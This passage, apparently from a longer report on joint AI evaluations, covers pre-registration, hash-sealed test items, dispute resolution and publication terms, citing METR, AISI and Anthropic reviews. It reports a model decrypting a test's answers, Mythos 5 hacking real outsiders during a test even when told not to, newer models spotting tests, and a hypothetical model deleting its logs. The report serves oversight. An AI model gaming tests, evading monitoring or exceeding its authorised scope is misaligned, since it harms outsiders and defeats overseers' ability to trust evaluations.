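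Pre-registration can leave room for unplanned findings and corrections. Vaccaro recommends reporting unplanned findings as exploratory and confirming the important ones in a new registered test. Alder and Birch would publish the registered score first, then the corrected score with the reason for the correction, so readers could judge both. They can also plan for some surprises with conditional rules. For example, if a model fails fewer than 1% of practice scenarios, the partners switch to a harder set already agreed on.

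The label should limit what the partners claim without delaying their response. If someone testing outside the plan sees Y delete its own logs, Birch should investigate that day. But Birch and Alder can't say how often Y does this, or that it does so more than X, until they have tested X and Y on fresh scenarios.

Vaccaro argues that even cheap experiments should be registered, because their low cost makes it easy to search for a flattering result. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in registration when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, presumably because anyone can repeat it. But publishing the code doesn't help much, since people who rerun the final version learn nothing about the versions the researchers abandoned. The case for registration is stronger for developers, because outsiders often can't rerun the test. They may have no access to the model,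 and the test items may be secret.

### Dating a plan without publishing it

Some test items should not be public. Questions about pathogens could help an attacker, and any published item may end up in a model's training data or search results. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model recognized a web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Posting test items online in encrypted form is therefore not a safe way to keep them from a model.

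The partners can publish a fingerprint of the file instead. The SHA-256 function turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. If Alder and Birch publish the string today and release the file in March, anyone with the file can check that it hasn't changed. *What Does a Harness Repair?* combined a fingerprint with a public registry. It registered its plan on November 3, 2026, under an embargo until July 2027, and recorded the fingerprint. The embargo ended early, when the paper was posted.

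The partners can publish most of the plan from the start, including the number of runs, the margin, the exclusions and the meaning of each outcome. Only the scenarios and answer keys need to be sealed. The partners should use an outside registry to record the plan's date, since the owner of a private code repository can rewrite its history.

A partner could still cheat in a few ways. If a sealed file contains only a short entry, such as a threshold, a rival can compute the fingerprints of all the likely thresholds to find the match. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this. Alder could also seal ten plans with ten different margins and later open the one that suits it, so both partners should sign a single list of every fingerprint. Finally, a fingerprint proves only that a file existed by a certain date, not that nobody had run the tests yet.

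The order of the steps matters for the same reason. If Birch sees Alder's scenarios while it is still training Y, it can train Y to pass them. Alder should therefore seal its scenarios first, and Birch should register a fingerprint of Y's finished weights (the numbers that make up the model) before Alder opens the file. The fingerprint reveals nothing about Y. But Alder can reach Y only through an API, so it cannot check that the server is running those weights. Someone both companies trust would have to inspect the server.

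## Settling disputes over results

A registered plan cannot cover every disagreement, so Alder and Birch also need a way to handle those that arise after they have the results. In two recent cases, separate organizations published their readings of the same evidence. METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and AISI and Anthropic each investigated a test that had gone badly wrong.

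### One rating, different reasons

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to the outside commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic based its argument on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that they are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment nobody has noticed, and that its safeguards would probably mitigate many kinds of harm.

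METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October. The reviewers thought the rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

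METR's and Anthropic's ratings agreed, but their reasons differed. A rating that depends on limited capabilities may no longer hold for the next model, while one that depends on good training and monitoring could last longer. Partners who agree on a conclusion should therefore also publish their reasons for it.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could share this conclusion with readers, who could not check it without seeing the examples.

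METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on a different section of Anthropic's previous report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly because of its own later tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

A disagreement about wording followed in November. Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns a doubling of the rate of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had publicly described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly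 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Better measurement would probably not have settled whether they had. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

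### Two accounts of a failed test

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations outside the exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

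Each organization could have blamed the other. According to Cyber Daily, AISI admitted that it had misconfigured the tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution and pushing the models toward more transgressive methods. AISI had also not thought it clearly necessary to tell a model with alignment training to leave outsiders alone. At first, it was unsure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August.

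AISI investigated using the logs and a series of reruns. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model just before a key action, edited its notes on its earlier work, and simulated everything that happened next. With about four edits suggesting that the target was a real person, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that going ahead would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even with 16 edits, it went ahead in every observed run. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A sincere belief that the target was fictional therefore does not fully explain its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues think it engaged in "motivated reasoning", accepting bad arguments that let it continue with the task.

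The two organizations published their accounts of the incident on the same day in October and largely agreed on its severity. AISI (2026) called it serious, although it caused no real-world harm, and Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had been more defensive elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a critic's complaint that the company told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that such incidents were best explained by misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

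The two accounts differ on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 carried out an unsanctioned attack in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a suspicion Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Settling the question would require scenarios that the newer models do not recognize as tests.

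AISI and Anthropic worked closely together and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two fully separate investigations would have been. They have shared the transcripts with METR for an independent review. Their arrangement for sensitive material would suit rival developers. A few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted ones.

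### Four kinds of dispute

Disputes over a joint evaluation mostly concern one of four questions, and each needs a different remedy.

| Question | Remedy | Real example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the test run as planned? | Both sides read the logs, repair the fault and rerun | AISI's tasks had no apparent solution |
| Is the score right? | Both sides regrade the answers without knowing which model wrote them | Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no" |
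| What does the score mean? | The reading registered in advance, then a dissenting statement | AISI and Anthropic differ on why newer models behave better |
| Does the harm matter? | None by testing. The report presents it as a difference of priorities | OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks, and Google DeepMind added manipulation |

A dissenting statement is a signed account, published with the results, of how one side reads them differently.

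Suppose Alder and Birch run the deception test from their sample plan, in which both models attempt each of 150 scenarios 12 times. The grader flags 144 of the 1,800 answers from Alder's model X as deceptive (8%) and 54 of the 1,800 from Birch's model Y (3%), and Alder objects to the result.

**Did the test run as planned?** Alder says a faulty tool falsely reported files as saved, so X's false reports were mistakes rather than deception. The logs confirm this for five scenarios. The partners repair the tool and rerun those scenarios with both models, because rerunning only X would give X a second chance that Y did not get. X's total falls to 126 (7%), and Y's stays at 54.

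**Is the score right?** Alder now complains that the grader misreads X's style. Staff from both companies separately regrade all 180 flagged answers, mixed with 180 that the grader passed. Regrading only the flagged answers could lower a model's rate but never raise it, which would favor the model with more flags. They find no errors among the passed answers or Y's flagged ones. They agree that 9 of X's flagged answers were honest but disagree about another 18, so X's rate is between 5.5% (99 answers) and 6.5% (117).

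Before they call in an arbiter, the partners should check whether the 18 answers could change the conclusion. With the earlier allowance for repeated runs of the same scenario, the 90% interval for the difference between X and Y is 0.9 to 4.1 points if Alder is right about those answers and 1.8 to 5.2 if Birch is. Both intervals exclude zero and extend past the agreed margin of 3 points, so the models are "different, and perhaps by enough to matter" either way. The partners can then publish both results without an arbiter.

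**What does the score mean?** The plan requires Alder to add monitoring if X is worse. Alder argues that X counts as worse only if the whole interval is above 3 points. The sample plan does not cover this, and Alder and Birch should have settled it before testing. If they had registered that X counts as worse whenever the interval is above zero and reaches 3 points, Alder would have to add the monitoring. It could still write a dissenting statement arguing, for instance, that the scenarios put more pressure on a model than customers do. The statement should name a result that would change Alder's mind, so that the next evaluation can test for it.

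Two companies can agree on a result but disagree about whether the harm matters. Alder accepts the measured rate of false reports but regards them as a quality problem, since its customers check the work. Birch would not release a model with that rate. More runs would not settle this, so the joint report gives the rate and one sentence from each company about what it would do.

Companies often present disagreements about priorities as complaints about method, because blaming a faulty tool sounds better than admitting they care little about the risk. Before rerunning a test, the partners can ask the objecting company whether it will accept the result if the measured rate stays the same. If it won't, the dispute is probably not about the method.

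### Ways to decide

Some disputes will remain, especially over grades that affect the conclusion. The partners can let an adjudicator make a binding ruling, which is quick and suits narrow questions such as whether an answer was deceptive. The arbiter in Kahneman's protocol had much the same role.

A party can stall a dispute process by blocking the adjudicator's appointment. In December 2019, the World Trade Organization's appeals body became unable to hear new cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges. Alder and Birch should therefore name the adjudicator and a substitute before testing begins, when neither knows which of them will need a favorable ruling.

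An adjudicator can also just give advice. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but cannot order airlines or regulators to follow its recommendations. Yet it has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of them. Public advice from a respected body can evidently be effective, although the board also has legal powers to obtain evidence that an AI evaluator would lack. Companies will probably accept nothing stronger than advice on whether to delay a release.

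In final-offer arbitration, each side makes a proposal and the arbiter must pick one of them unchanged. Major League Baseball has used this method for salary disputes since 1974. The rule is meant to discourage exaggeration. If an arbiter tends to split the difference, Alder gains by insisting that none of the 18 disputed answers was deceptive, and Birch by insisting that all of them were. Under the rule, an extreme proposal is likely to lose.

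The rule does not bring the proposals all the way together, however. Suppose that both companies think the arbiter's own count is normally distributed around *m* with standard deviation σ, and that the arbiter picks the closer proposal. A more extreme proposal gains more if it wins but wins less often. If each company wants the best average outcome, their best proposals are

*m* ± σ√(π/2), or about *m* ± 1.25σ.

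With *m* = 9 and σ = 3, Alder proposes about 5 deceptive answers and Birch about 13. If the arbiter is less predictable, with σ = 6, they propose about 1 and 17, hardly better than before. Arbiters should therefore publish their standards and past rulings.

A more basic problem with using final-offer arbitration for safety results is that it can lead to publishing a figure the arbiter believes is wrong. An arbiter who thinks 9 of the answers were deceptive has to choose 5 or 13. That is acceptable when setting a salary but not when reporting a measurement. The rule suits decisions where the partners need a reasonable compromise, such as who pays for extra runs or how long a company gets to fix a fault.

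A panel depends less on one person's priorities. If three members are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). But if Alder and Birch each appoint a member who always votes in that company's favor, the third member decides every case and the panel is right only 80% of the time. It is better for both companies to accept all three members, since a side may ignore a panel its opponents chose, as the median skeptic would have done in the forecasting project on AI risk. A panel should also publish how its votes split, as METR did when it disclosed that its staff were not unanimous about how fast Anthropic was accelerating.

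The last option is parallel publication, in which each side publishes its own reading and nobody settles the dispute. The American and British institutes did this with their conflicting results for o1, as did AISI and Anthropic with the July incident. This approach takes little effort and neither side can dominate, but it leaves readers to resolve the conflict, and many will read only one account. The partners can reduce that problem by putting both readings in one document, with one summary that neither can change alone.

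Most joint evaluations could sensibly use binding rulings on faults and grades, non-binding advice on what the tested company should do, and separate statements from each developer on what the results mean and which priorities should apply.

### Publication and the risk of a veto

None of this helps if the tested company can block publication of the results. METR's terms with Anthropic have varied considerably within a few months. METR wrote the first draft of a summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could then edit it (METR, 2026). METR had stronger rights in its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) describes them.

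| METR's work | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Mythos 5.1 (September) | Review and edit the text | METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's own document about the model |
| Review of the misalignment section (October) | Veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback but kept its conclusions |
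| Study of research acceleration (November) | Redact non-public information, but METR could disclose this and whether it mattered | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic's veto could still do harm even though the company did not use it in October. Evaluators who know that a company can block their work may soften it before the company sees it, perhaps without noticing, and outsiders cannot detect this.

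The November terms are better because they let readers know where evidence was missing. Even so, Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That concern is fair, and it would be stronger in a joint evaluation, where the partner is one of those laboratories.

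An adjudicator who can read everything could resolve many disputes over redactions. The contract could limit redactions to a few listed kinds of information, such as trade secrets, dangerous instructions and unrepaired security flaws. If Birch thought Alder had redacted a finding merely because it was embarrassing, the adjudicator would decide. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier report. An adjudicator with both versions could also say whether the public one is misleading.

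The tested company needs time to respond because testers make mistakes. The partners might give it ten working days to submit factual corrections and another ten to submit a dissenting statement, then publish the results whether or not it has replied. Urgent security flaws would justify a longer delay with a fixed end date. The contract should also include the clause from Kahneman's protocol that lets the arbiter publish even if one side withdraws.

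When a company's comments lead to changes, evaluators should publish both versions. In May, METR released both its original review and an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, and it recommended that people read the original.

### Who could adjudicate

Government institutes have the technical staff and do not sell models. But they have their own interests, such as CAISI's stated aim of advocating for the United States, and they can become parties to a dispute. AISI was open about its mistakes in the July incident, but it could not have ruled impartially on whether its own set-up or Anthropic's model was more to blame.

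Nonprofit evaluators know the subject just as well, but some critics doubt their independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He was criticizing Amodei's September pledge to give embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's.

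METR's published work counts against the strongest version of this criticism, that METR simply does what Anthropic wants. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate" and suggested that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating each time, so these reviews do not show what would happen if it concluded that the risk was high, when both organizations would be under much greater pressure.

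The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic has also hired METR to investigate a separate set of incidents in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and employees, but the agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both agree. An evaluator in that position may worry that harsh findings will end its access. Alder and Birch could avoid this by appointing an adjudicator for a fixed term, paying the whole fee in advance from a joint fund, and giving neither company the power to dismiss it alone. They should also exclude anyone who has recently worked closely with only one of them.

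Another possibility is an industry body, such as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning. Such a body could maintain a list of qualified adjudicators and common rules for logs, regrading and deadlines, so that each pair of developers wouldn't have to negotiate its own. It would be a poor choice to rule on individual disputes if its founders appointed its leaders and paid its costs, especially in a case between a founder and a smaller rival.

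For now, the most practical way to settle disputes is probably a panel of three people from different kinds of organization, such as a government institute, a nonprofit and a university. They would have different ties and priorities, so they would be less likely to share a bias.

### Whether companies act on the findings

Developers do respond to outside evaluators, at least in writing. After METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent METR a revised version in March, which METR (2026) also reviewed. Anthropic's November filing about its AI research threshold came five days after METR suggested that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed that threshold, though the timing does not prove that METR's review prompted the filing.

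After the July incident, AISI also stopped leaving internet access on by default in its hacking tests and improved its security and monitoring.

The changes in these cases were to documents and testing procedures. No developer held back a model because an outside evaluator objected, though METR never concluded that the risk was high enough to call for it. Alder and Birch could make inaction more visible by requiring a written reply to every finding within a month. The company replying would have to say what it will change and by when, or explain why it will change nothing. The other company could publish a list of the findings that got no reply.
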